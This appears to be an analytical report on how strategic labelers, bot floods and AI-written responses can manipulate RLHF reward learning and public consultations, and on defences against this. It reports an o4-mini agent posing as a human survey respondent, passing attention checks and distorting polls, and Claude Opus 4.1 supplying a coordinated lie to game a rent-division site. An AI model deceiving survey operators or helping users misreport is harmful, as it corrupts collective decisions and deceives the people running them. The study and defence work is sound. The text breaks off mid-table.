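With a 60–40 split, A leads by 160 points to 140, and 21 of B's 40 supporters have to lie. With three responses, the number of liars needed is always one more than A's lead in supporters, so manipulation is still easier when the split is even.

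Each liar also has more influence when the pool of responses is larger. Suppose there are ten responses and every honest labeler puts A and B in the top two places. If a liar moves A from second place to last, A loses eight points instead of one. Three liars can then overturn the 60–40 result, and a single liar can overturn the 51–49 one. Each liar has to rank A below all eight weak responses, though, which gives an operator more chances to notice.

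Adding near-copies of an option can change the winner even when every labeler reports honestly. Conitzer and colleagues point out that Borda is badly affected by "clones", options that people rank next to each other, and that a chatbot can easily produce very similar responses. Suppose 60 labelers rank A first, then B, then a paraphrase of B, while 40 rank B first, then the paraphrase, then A. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins although 60% of labelers prefer A. If participants can submit responses as well as judge them, the operator should merge duplicates before collecting any comparisons.

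### One labeler against ten

Some newer methods fit a separate reward function for each labeler or group and then combine the results. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether labelers can manipulate these methods. In its model, each of *k* labelers compares *n* fixed pairs of responses. Every response has *d* measurable features, such as accuracy or length, and a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those features. Labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. A labeler misreports by labeling as though they had different weights. The method is meant to find the policy (the trained model's way of choosing responses) that gives labelers the highest average reward.

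A labeler can gain by lying. Suppose one labeler values only accuracy and another values only warmth. Response *a* scores ½ on both, while response *b* scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. A method that adds up rewards picks *a*, because its total is 1 and *b*'s is ¾. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, *a*'s total falls to ½, below *b*'s ¾, and the method picks *b*. The first labeler's true reward rises from ½ to ¾. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximize the reward of the worst-off labeler.

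They also prove that a single strategic labeler can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. The table illustrates their construction with eleven labelers and rounder numbers. The method assumes that no labeler's weights exceed 1 in overall size.

| | Accuracy | Humor | Bullet points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response *a* | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Response *b* | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| True weights of each of ten labelers | 0.099 | 0 | 0 |
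| True weights of the eleventh labeler | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights the eleventh labeler reports | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If everyone reports honestly, *a* is worth 9.9 to the group and *b* is worth 0.1. The eleventh labeler prefers *b*, but can't get it by exaggerating a love of humor, because their weight on humor is already at the limit. If they instead claim to love bullet points, *b*'s apparent value rises to 10 and *b* wins. The eleventh labeler gains 0.1, while the other ten lose a total of 9.9.

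The lie works even though ten of the eleven labelers prefer *a*. It works because the ten labelers' combined weight on accuracy is less than the most one person can claim, and because nobody has an opinion about bullet points that would offset the claim. If each of the ten gave accuracy a weight of 1, *a* would be worth 100 and the lie would fail. It would also fail if just one of them gave bullet points a weight of −0.02, since *b*'s total would then be 9.8.

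Kleine Buening and colleagues designed the case to make the damage as large as possible, so it does not show how often real labelers could cause such damage. It does show that an operator who looks only for evenly divided questions will miss some of the danger, because a feature that nobody cares about can be just as useful to a labeler who misreports.

### The cost of removing every incentive to lie

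A method can be strategyproof, but only by giving up a great deal in some cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof RLHF method will, for some preferences, achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible total reward. More data doesn't help. The proof turns reward learning into an election:

1. Take any election with *k* voters and several alternatives. Make each alternative a response with its own feature, so that labelers can value every response independently.
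2. Give each labeler a reward of 1 for their favorite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and almost nothing for the rest.
3. Run the RLHF method on these labelers and elect whichever response it picks. If no labeler can gain by lying to the method, no voter can gain by lying in this election.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the election must then have a dictator or be unable to elect more than two of the alternatives.
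5. Suppose there is a dictator whose favorite is everyone else's last choice, while the others all favor the dictator's second choice. The method picks a response worth about 1 in total when another is worth almost *k*. If only two responses can ever win, suppose that everyone wants something else. The total is then close to zero.

Following a randomly chosen labeler can still produce a poor outcome. Suppose five labelers have five different favorites, each worth 1 to the labeler who prefers it and almost nothing to the others, and all five have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared second choice is worth 4.95 in total, but following a randomly chosen labeler always yields a total of about 1.

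### Taking the median labeler

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting which policies are possible and by tolerating a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows (an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable):

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
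2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, which is larger when there are fewer comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the confidence regions, which gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its worst result over that set, and choose the policy with the best score.

In the bullet-point example, ten labelers give bullet points a weight of 0 and one claims a weight of 1. The median is 0, so the lie has no effect. The median weight for accuracy is 0.099, and *a* wins.

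The guarantee assumes that the average features a policy can produce form a box, meaning that the model can raise or lower any feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction the median labeler wants, so only the sign of each median matters. This amounts to a separate two-option majority vote on each feature, so labelers can't gain by misreporting.

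Real features often conflict, as accuracy and brevity do. Suppose the model must choose between one accurate response and one brief one, and three labelers have these weights:

| Labeler | Accuracy | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amina | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The brief response wins under the median weights, and Ben and Carla prefer it. If Amina claims a weight of 1 for accuracy, the median for accuracy rises to 0.9 and the accurate response wins. When features have to be traded off, the result depends on the size of each median as well as its sign, so labelers can again gain by exaggerating.

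Even when the box assumption holds, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, because the algorithm sees noisy choices instead of the weights themselves. Someone who mildly likes warm replies may happen to choose in a way that looks like a mild dislike. Exaggerating protects them against this. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler *i*'s gain from lying is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

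The bound falls with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons per labeler. The factor κᵢ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the features that a policy could produce. If a feature differs in only 1% of the pairs, it can contribute ten times as much to the bound as a feature that differs by the same amount in every pair. Labelers can't change κᵢ by lying, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their choices.

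The guarantee against misreporting requires good coverage of every possible policy, because a labeler who lies might push the model toward any of them. Guarantees for honest data usually require good coverage only of the best policy, so a set of comparisons may be adequate for training on honest labels and still leave room for manipulation.

The method also has drawbacks. Part of its error is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of labelers and *n* is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of labelers doubles, each needs four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant, so the total rises eightfold. The operator must also record who gave each label, which pooled RLHF does not require.

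Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the average as the number of labelers grows, so the policy approaches the best one. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not if a minority cares much more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 students find the information slightly annoying, with a weight of −0.1, and 20 need it, with a weight of 2. The average is +0.32 but the median is −0.1, and adding students in the same proportions changes neither number. Standard RLHF has the same fault, since most labelers prefer responses that leave the grant out. Both rules serve the students who need the information worst, so those students have the strongest reason to look for a misreport that would change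 the outcome.

### Testing for indifference and thin data

An operator who knows which labeler gave each label can use this model to test for manipulability before training:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their own comparisons, and treat these as their true preferences.
2. For each feature, count the comparisons in which the two responses clearly differ and the labelers who have a clear preference. A low count of either marks a feature worth attacking.
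3. Replace one labeler's choices with those of someone who cares only about such a feature. Refit the rewards and find the new policy.
4. Score the new policy by the labeler's original weights. If the score has risen, that labeler can gain by misreporting.
5. Repeat this for other labelers and other lies, and for small groups of labelers with similar weights.

The test can find lies that would benefit a labeler, but it can't prove that none exist, because there are too many possible lies to try. It also assumes that the original labels are honest. If a labeler has already lied, the test measures their gains using the preferences they faked. When the test finds a weak feature, the operator can collect more comparisons in which that feature differs while the others stay roughly equal. This fixes the weakness if it came from too little data. If labelers don't care about the feature, it will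 stay weak, but the new comparisons will show that indifference is the reason.

### Answering in proportion

In the example with 51 supporters of A and 49 of B, labelers benefit from lying because training picks one winner. They would have less to gain if the system answered A 51% of the time and B 49%.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled RLHF can work this way. It considers a model that chooses between two responses with probabilities given by their fitted scores, instead of always choosing the higher-scoring one. Averaged over all prompts, every labeler then gets the same reward as if the system picked a random labeler for each prompt and followed that person's choice. Under that rule, a labeler who marks the response they like less as better only makes that response more likely.

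This result holds only if rewards are weighted sums of known features, as in Kleine Buening's model, and the mix of prompts and response pairs is the same in training as in use. It also requires labelers who always choose the response they prefer. A labeler who would honestly choose one response 60% of the time can gain by choosing it every time. They cannot exaggerate further, because a label records which response they chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

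If the last stage of training pushes a chatbot hard toward the highest-scoring response, labelers again gain by burying a rival. Engineers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, so most real systems probably fall between the two cases.

Following random labelers can lead to large losses when a small group has a strong preference and the majority weakly prefers the opposite, as with the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case. They then tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last with 2,387 annotators. It lost only a limited share of the best achievable total in each dataset, because this pattern of preferences was uncommon. On the chatbot data, some annotators still did worse than if the model had chosen at random.

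In a related approach, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits how much a group can gain by lying rather than trying to remove the incentive. For each response, the method finds the rival that the most labelers prefer to it and records the share *u* who still prefer the response, which is the largest share that could have it as their favorite. The model then gives each response with probability proportional to its *u*.

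With 51 supporters of A and 49 of B, the shares are 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0 for C. Even if all 49 supporters of B falsely rank A last, A's closest contest is still 51–49 and C still loses to B every time. The shares therefore stay the same, and B's supporters gain nothing by misreporting.

If a group makes up a share *w* of the labelers, it cannot raise the probability of its favorite response above

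u/(u + 1 − w) ≤ (w + 1)/2

where *u* is the share recorded for that response. The simpler bound on the right is weak for small groups, since it allows a group of 10% to reach 55%. The bound on the left is often much tighter. If 30% of labelers prefer the group's favorite to its strongest rival, the limit is 25%. A group with less than half the labelers can't push its favorite past 50% unless more than half of all labelers prefer that response to every rival.

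Kim and colleagues tested whether labelers gain by misreporting, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. In each trial, they let one group that shared a favorite movie choose the best lie, and measured how much more often the system recommended that movie.

| Method | Average gain from lying, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| RLHF | 5.5 |
| Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a mix of responses that no rival beats on average | 1.7 |
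| Proportional method | 0.09 |

RLHF recommends a single movie, so a group's lie either gets its favorite recommended or has no effect. An average gain of 5.5 points means that about one group in 18 could get its favorite recommended by lying. The proportional method was more robust, but people preferred the recommendations of its purest form to random ones only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. A setting that favors popular movies closes this gap but makes manipulation easier again. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee proportional representation and always choose the option that beats every other one head to head.

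### Paying for honesty

Payments can be designed so that labelers earn less when they lie. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats such payments, along with strategyproof training, as part of designing data collection, since labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated.

The standard scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. In the bullet-point example, the liar's report causes the other ten labelers a total loss of 9.9. The liar would have to pay 9.9 to gain 0.1, and so would do better by reporting honestly.

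*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) combines these payments with pairwise comparisons in an electricity market where a grid operator pays households to shift when they use appliances. Households compare options, and the operator estimates their costs from the answers and bases the payments on those estimates. The most that a household can gain by lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons it makes.

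VCG is harder to apply to chatbots. The operator would have to express labelers' preferences in money and charge those whose reports change the result, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say such payments are often impractical. VCG also fails when small groups misreport together. If a second labeler joins the bullet-point lie, *b* appears to be worth 20. Removing just one liar still leaves *b* ahead by 10 to 9.9, so neither liar's report changes the result and neither pays anything.

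Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their answers correlate with other people's, so the operator doesn't need to know the right answer. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that honesty earns the best average score under existing schemes, but may not be best for a labeler whose pay isn't proportional to their score. For example, a labeler who gets a bonus above some cutoff cares about the chance of reaching it, not the average score. Zhang and colleagues want honesty to give at least as good a chance of reaching the cutoff as misreporting, wherever the cutoff is set. No existing scheme meets this standard without strong assumptions, so they propose one that does for questions with two possible answers. Even a perfect scheme would remove only the financial motive to misreport, and a labeler who wants to change the chatbot may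 still accept lower pay to do so.

### Do labelers know enough to lie?

A labeler usually sees a small share of the prompts and none of the other labels. To bury a rival, a supporter of B has to know that A is the main threat and that C is not. A wrong guess can backfire. If all 49 supporters of B rank A last and all 51 supporters of A rank B last, A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98, so C comes within two points of winning even though everyone honestly ranks it last.

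In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much information a voter needs to manipulate an election. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to cast false ballots that would improve the result for one voter, under eight voting rules and in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received that voter's preferences and limited information about everyone else's, such as which of each pair of candidates a majority preferred.

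Under Borda, that information was enough for large gains, and small networks could learn to exploit it. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was much harder to manipulate with limited information, though a manipulator who knew every ballot could still gain a good deal. With six candidates, knowing only how many first choices each one had barely helped a manipulator, except under first-choice counting.

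These elections were small, and Holliday and colleagues note that a single voter can almost never change the result of an election with thousands of voters. Reward learning may be closer to the small case, despite its many labels. InstructGPT relied on roughly forty contractors, about twice the largest group in the experiment, and each of them supplied many labels. However, the networks were trained on thousands of elections with known outcomes, while a labeler rarely learns what effect a label had.

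Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance may reduce manipulation, but they compare relying on it to relying on secrecy for computer security. Labelers can talk to each other, study the published chatbot to see which responses tend to win, or ask an AI system for advice. Ignorance probably protects best against elaborate lies such as the one about bullet points, which requires knowing what everyone else is indifferent to. It does little to prevent plain exaggeration, because a labeler can pick the same side every time without knowing anything about other labelers.

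## Checking for fake participants and machine-written strategy

The labelers who train a chatbot are usually real people hired by a company. Anyone can respond to an open web form, however, and one person with a simple program can submit thousands of responses. If extra responses take almost no effort, an attacker can send enough of them to overturn even a very wide margin.

### The UK vaping consultation

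In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care opened an eight-week consultation on smoking and vaping. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department received 118,756 responses and judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them, or 76%. It analyzed the remaining 27,921. Among those who answered a question about restricting the sale and supply of disposable vapes, 79.6% supported restrictions, 18% opposed them and 2.4% did not know.

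Two public health researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, obtained data on the flagged responses through a freedom of information request and published a study in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Almost all the flagged responses focused on disposable vapes and opposed the restrictions, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered only three of the consultation's 71 questions, and none contained written comments. It also reports that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions.

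Supporters led by 62 percentage points, or about 17,200 people if all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question. No small, fixed group of hostile voters could have overturned that lead, but an attacker could have produced a tie with less than a fifth of the flood.

If everything had been counted, opponents would have led by about 73,600, and a comparison audit with a 5% risk limit would have confirmed that false majority after 11 readings.

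### How far to trust the flagging

The department flagged responses whose data did not fit the path a person takes through the form. Many were duplicates that arrived in rapid succession from a few internet addresses. The department has not published its exact methods, and it refused to give Maani and Gilmore the technical data they needed to check the classification.

The result would hold even if the department had wrongly flagged a fair number of real responses. Real opponents would outnumber supporters only if more than 17,200 of the flagged responses, or about 19%, came from real people. If one in ten did, supporters would still lead by about 8,100. It is harder to put a limit on the number of fake responses among the 27,921 that the department accepted, because responses from a program that imitated a person well enough would have passed the check.

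Nobody has established who sent the flood of responses. Maani and Gilmore think its size and consistent direction suggest a coordinated campaign, but they say they can't identify its source, its purpose or any commercial sponsor from the data. The Guardian attributed the responses to AI, but the study doesn't specify the technology, and a short script can tick three boxes without AI.

The department also aggregated the responses without AI. It counted the tick-box answers and used a topic model, software that groups texts by the words they share, to sort individuals' written comments for officials to review. The case is therefore evidence about open participation, not language models. Since then, the Scottish Government has used an AI tool called Consult to review consultation responses. Government Technology's *"Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation* quotes a UK minister who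 expected several departments to adopt Consult. If a future flood of responses includes written comments, it could distort an AI's summary as well as the count.

### Weighing the margin by cost

A percentage margin leaves out how much it costs to add an input. Let *M* be the addition margin and *c* the cost of getting one more input accepted. Let *F* be the fixed cost of preparing the attack, *V* what the outcome is worth to the attacker, and *p* how much the false result would raise the chance of that outcome. The attack pays if

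F + M × c < p × V

The product M × c is the *cost-weighted margin*. The factor *p* is often well below 1 because a government can ignore the result of a consultation.

The table compares four consultations. The costs per input are invented for illustration.

| Consultation | Honest split | Fake inputs needed | Cost of each | Cost-weighted margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open web form | 79.6% to 18% of 27,921 | 17,200 | £0.001 | £17 |
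| Form that requires a phone number | 79.6% to 18% of 27,921 | 17,200 | £1 | £17,200 |
| Form with identity checks | 79.6% to 18% of 27,921 | 17,200 | £50 | £860,000 |
| Form with identity checks | 51% to 49% of 2,000 | 40 | £50 | £2,000 |

Overturning the near tie with identity checks costs more than 100 times as much as overturning the landslide on the open form. Suppose a company would lose £1 million if a ban went ahead, and expects a false majority to raise its chance of stopping the ban by five percentage points. The attack is worth £50,000 to the company, so it would be unprofitable only in the third consultation. With a margin of 17,200, an operator would need each fake input to cost about £3 to make the attack unprofitable.

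Filters raise *c* by making some attempts fail. If each attempt costs *a* and the filter accepts a share *s* of attempts, *c* is *a*/*s*. A filter that stops 99% of fake responses would raise the cost-weighted margin of the open form from £17 to about £1,700, which is still very little. This figure overstates the protection, because an attacker who finds one pattern that passes the filter can reuse it.

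The cost per input may also rise as an attack grows. A campaigner's relatives might respond for free, but the campaigner has to buy, borrow or steal the thousandth real identity. An attacker could also pay real people to respond. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) concerns an Irish consultation on vaping that received 15,821 responses. If each response comes from a different real person, *c* is roughly the size of the incentive, and a bot filter won't help.

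### Detecting machine-written answers

The vaping bots were easy to recognize because they behaved so little like people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a respondent that is much harder to catch, using OpenAI's o4-mini model. It completes a survey as follows:

1. The program assigns itself an age, education, income, home state and other traits.
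2. It reads each question, including any images or video, along with its own earlier answers.
3. The model chooses an answer that fits the assigned person.
4. The program enters the answer with realistic reading times and mouse movements, and types any text one key at a time, with typos and corrections.

A language model posing as a human survey respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the model typed 17 every time. It could also follow instructions to distort a poll's result.

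It had some weaknesses. It named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, and it refused to endorse two statements on a questionnaire about wanting chaos. Westwood fixed the second problem with a small change to the instructions, but didn't use it in the experiments.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate separate risks. One member of Rothschild's group works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their objection still has some merit, since building a convincing fake respondent doesn't show how many real surveys contain one. Westwood acknowledges that no precise measure exists.

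Other experiments suggest that detection depends on how hard the person using the AI tries to hide it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that operated a web browser often admitted to being AI, and some refused to answer surveys meant for people. Westwood's program, by contrast, had instructions to answer as a human would. A direct question about AI may therefore catch someone who casually hands a survey to an assistant, but not an attacker who has told the assistant to lie.

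*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared human answers to three real surveys with answers from several language models. Existing detectors readily caught simple AI use, but did little better than chance when an agent kept up one consistent persona. These agents still left traces in how they behaved across a whole survey. A method that combined the traces raised the detectors' average score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This advantage may not last, because targeted instructions to the agent can hide individual traces.

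Checking the answers by hand isn't a dependable alternative. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a test in which readers recognized AI-written texts only about 40% of the time.

Detectors can also remove many comments from real people. Suppose 100 of 2,000 comments are fake, and a detector catches 80% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine comments. It flags 80 fake comments and 95 genuine ones.

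The operator of a public consultation mainly needs to know whether each response comes from a different eligible person. Whether a machine wrote the words often doesn't matter. A participant might ask a chatbot to turn her sincere view into a clear paragraph, and deleting it would discard that view. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Timing, duplicate submissions and shared internet addresses are better evidence of fake participants than writing style, although a careful attacker can disguise them too.

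A useful test is to count the responses with and without the flagged ones. If both counts have the same winner, mistakes in the flagging matter little. In the vaping consultation, the winner changed, so the result depended on the department's classification. That is a strong reason to let an independent reviewer examine the technical data in confidence.

### Chatbots that suggest a lie

Real participants may also misreport, and AI can help them do it. Spliddit, a website that divides rent among housemates, asks each person how much each room is worth to them, with the values adding up to the total rent. It then assigns rooms and prices so that nobody would prefer someone else's room at its price. If several divisions meet this condition, it picks the one in which the worst-off person gains the most. People can manipulate this rule, but its designers expected few people to know how.

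In *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1 in plain English about five housemates, A to E, sharing an apartment that costs $36. They asked how A, B and C could keep D and E out of the three best rooms. The model explained the rule and gave all three false values to enter. Each would claim that a different one of the best rooms was worth $15.

The researchers entered the values in Spliddit's public demo, and A, B and C got the three rooms. The table shows whether the housemates were better off, based on their honest values. A housemate's gain is the honest value of their room minus their rent.

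| Housemate | Honest room and rent | Gain | Room and rent after the lie | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Room 5, $4.20 | $0.80 | Room 1, $9.20 | $0.80 |
| B | Room 4, $5.20 | $0.80 | Room 2, $9.20 | −$0.20 |
| C | Room 2, $9.20 | $0.80 | Room 3, $9.20 | −$1.20 |
| D | Room 1, $9.20 | $0.80 | Room 4, $5.20 | $0.80 |
| E | Room 3, $8.20 | $0.80 | Room 5, $3.20 | $0.80 |

A gained nothing from the lie, and B and C ended up worse off in monetary terms. D and E, whom the study calls victims, were exactly as well off as before. The lie benefited A, B and C only if they cared about excluding the others for its own sake.

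Another scenario has the same problem. D and E pretended to value every room almost equally, and their rents fell to $7 each. But the rooms they got were worth only $6 and $4 to them, so they lost $1 and $3, while each honest housemate gained $2.

The study therefore shows that someone with no expertise can get a detailed, usable lie from a chatbot, but not that the lie will benefit them. An assistant that can run code could easily find one that does, by trying thousands of false values and keeping only those that benefit the user as judged by their honest values. A public demo also lets people test a lie before using it.

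AI advice could also coordinate people who never meet. If many supporters of one option ask the same assistant how to help it win, they may all get the same advice and act as a bloc. This could give them enough people for a group lie to work, or it could make the lie backfire because too many people bury the same rival.

### Language models as strategic voters

People may eventually let AI agents vote for them, so it matters whether those agents misreport by default. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* offers a way to measure this through exhaustive search. The voter could benefit from a false ballot in only half of its 600 five-voter elections. The paper also varies the instructions, telling the voter to be honest in one version and to seek the best possible outcome in another.

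The benchmark's published results cover only simple non-AI strategies, but they still help in judging a language model's future score. In elections where a voter could gain by lying, a ballot chosen at random produces a gain 22% of the time.

| Voting rule | Random ballots that improve the result when a profitable lie exists |
| --- | --- |
| Borda | 13% |
| Approval (voters mark every option they accept) | 19% |
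| Copeland | 22% |
| First-choice count | 27% |
| Instant-runoff | 30% |

A model that found a lie that helped the voter in 25% of such elections would be doing well under Borda but worse than chance under instant-runoff voting. Random ballots also do the voter considerable harm when they backfire, which cancels out most of the gains from those that work. In the elections where lying can help, they improve the winner by an average of only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best possible ballot.

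In elections where no lie could help, 93% of random ballots still differed from the honest one. A model that votes erratically could therefore look highly strategic, so a tester has to measure successful and pointless lying separately. The voter in this test also knows every other ballot, which makes lying much easier than in most real consultations.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested language models in matching markets, which use people's rankings to assign them to jobs or schools. Under two procedures that other researchers had tested on people, AI agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did. One of these procedures isn't strategyproof, yet a different, strategyproof procedure did not always produce more truthful reports. A designer can't assume that AI agents will lie whenever lying would benefit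 them, or that a strategyproof rule will get the most truthful reports from them.

These agents chose for themselves how to report. A user who wants to win can tell an agent to look for a profitable lie, so honesty by default gives limited protection. Before opening a consultation, an operator can test for this risk by giving a current model the public instructions and asking it for the most effective misreport. The operator should then try that misreport on many plausible profiles and score the outcomes by the participant's honest preferences.

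### Identity checks

According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, most platforms for online research ask for little proof that a participant is human. Checking identities makes fake participants more expensive and prevents one person from responding twice, but it doesn't show whether someone paid the participant or who wrote an answer. Prolific advertises that it checks participants' identities, yet *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that in a pilot study there, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying and pasting suggests outside help but doesn't prove it.

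Identity checks also keep out some real people, such as those who lack documents or don't trust the organizer. Bot Mutiny reports that Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos made this point about the vaping consultation. This can change the result if the checks discourage one side more than the other. Suppose 55 of every 100 people support a proposal and 45 oppose it. If the checks deter a fifth of the supporters and none of the opponents, the proposal loses 44 to 45. To reverse the vaping consultation's split of 79.6% to 18%, they would have to deter more than three-quarters of the supporters. Strict checks are therefore more likely to change the outcome when the result is close.

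The other main drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. People may not criticize an employer or a government honestly if their name is attached to the response. But collecting no identifying information can make fraud harder to detect. The Irish consultation was meant only for residents of Ireland, and the health department accepted people's own statements that they lived there. It said it could not identify any response as fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information.

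An operator can reduce this conflict by separating the identity check from the opinion. One office confirms that a person is eligible and gives them a single-use code, while another receives the response with the code but never sees the name. The code doesn't protect a participant's identity if the two offices share records or if the participant reveals who they are in their answers.

### Random invitation

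An operator can draw names at random from a list of residents and send each person a single-use code. This limits attackers because they can't choose to take part. Suppose a city of one million adults invites 10,000 of them and 1,000 reply. A campaign with 500 loyal members could add 500 responses to an open consultation, but here only five of its members, on average, will be invited. To gain more influence, the campaign has to find other invited people and persuade or pay them.

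Random invitation works less well if many people ignore their invitations. If 1% of residents belong to a campaign and always reply, while only 10% of other residents do, campaign members make up about 9% of the responses. Reminders, payment for people's time and help with the form can narrow the gap in response rates by getting more of the other residents to reply.

The operator also needs a complete list of residents, because anyone missing from it cannot be invited. Random selection may miss people with a strong interest or special knowledge. The valid responses to the vaping consultation included 896 from organizations, and 148 respondents attached further evidence. A random sample of residents would probably have missed most of this material. An operator can keep an open form to collect evidence and arguments, and use the invited sample to estimate how many people hold each view.

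Running both also provides a check on the open form. If the people who replied resembled those who did not, a random sample of 400 people would measure opposition of about 20% to within roughly four percentage points. The open form might show 81% opposed for honest reasons, since people who care about an issue are more likely to seek out the form, but a gap of about 60 points would justify investigating the responses even if all of them had passed the filters.

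## Deciding what to do when a result is close

An operator may measure the margin, test the model and screen out fake participants, and still end up with 520 people on one side and 480 on the other. The possible responses are, roughly in order of cost:

| Response | Main cost | What it can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish as usual | None | Nothing |
| Publish the split | Almost none | Whether the result was close |
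| Audit more inputs | Hours of reading | Whether the AI read the inputs correctly |
| Gather more inputs | Weeks of work, and payments to participants | Whether the participants resemble the population |
| Pass the matter to people | Meetings, and often months of delay | What to do when opinion is divided |
| Abstain | Whatever it costs to leave the question open | Nothing |

Passing a close result to people can mean asking an elected council to decide or going back to the participants. Gudiño and colleagues suggest letting participants filter out manipulative text by choosing among summaries of different clusters of opinion before a model writes the consensus statement.

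### Ties in opinion and doubts about the count

Suppose an operator has verified every participant, people have read every response twice, and the result is 501 to 499. Further checking will not change anything. The operator has learned that opinion is almost evenly divided and can publish that finding.

Now suppose an AI coded the same 1,000 responses and nobody has checked its work. The true count could be 515 to 485, or the other side could be ahead. The operator doesn't yet know whether opinion is evenly divided, and reading more of the responses would settle it.

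Research on classifiers that can decline to answer makes a similar distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that more training data won't help a model where the available information doesn't determine the answer. It also describes *novelty rejection*, in which a model declines because an input is unlike anything in its training data. An AI might misread most comments written in an unfamiliar dialect, so even a reported 1,900–100 result could be unreliable, and a check applied only to close results would miss the problem.

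When a consultation has no clear winner, it should report "evenly divided", "mostly undecided" and "not yet established" as separate results. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* uses the label "ambiguous" for both a group split 2–2 and a group in which most people are unsure. The first group may need a compromise, while the second may need more information.

### Comparing a wrong result with no result

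Let *q* be the chance that the leading option is the wrong one, *L* the loss from publishing a wrong result, and *C* the cost of publishing no result. The operator should publish if

q × L < C

or, equivalently, if *q* is below C/L. This is a version of Chow's rule, published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out for two options. If an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the classifier should answer "yes" when the chance of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and otherwise decline. With two options, the less likely one never has more than a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining makes no sense if it costs at least half as much as an error.

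The penalty for declining to decide can differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a city that runs many consultations shouldn't use the same threshold for all of them.

Suppose a city asks a random sample of 1,000 residents whether its chatbot should give short answers by default and whether the city should sell a public park. Both questions split 520–480. If every split was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 10% chance on each question that most of the city's residents disagree with the sample's majority. The costs below are invented.

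| | Short answers by default | Sale of the park |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from a wrong result | £5,000 to change the setting back | £2,000,000 to buy back the land |
| Cost of no result | £2,000 | £50,000 |
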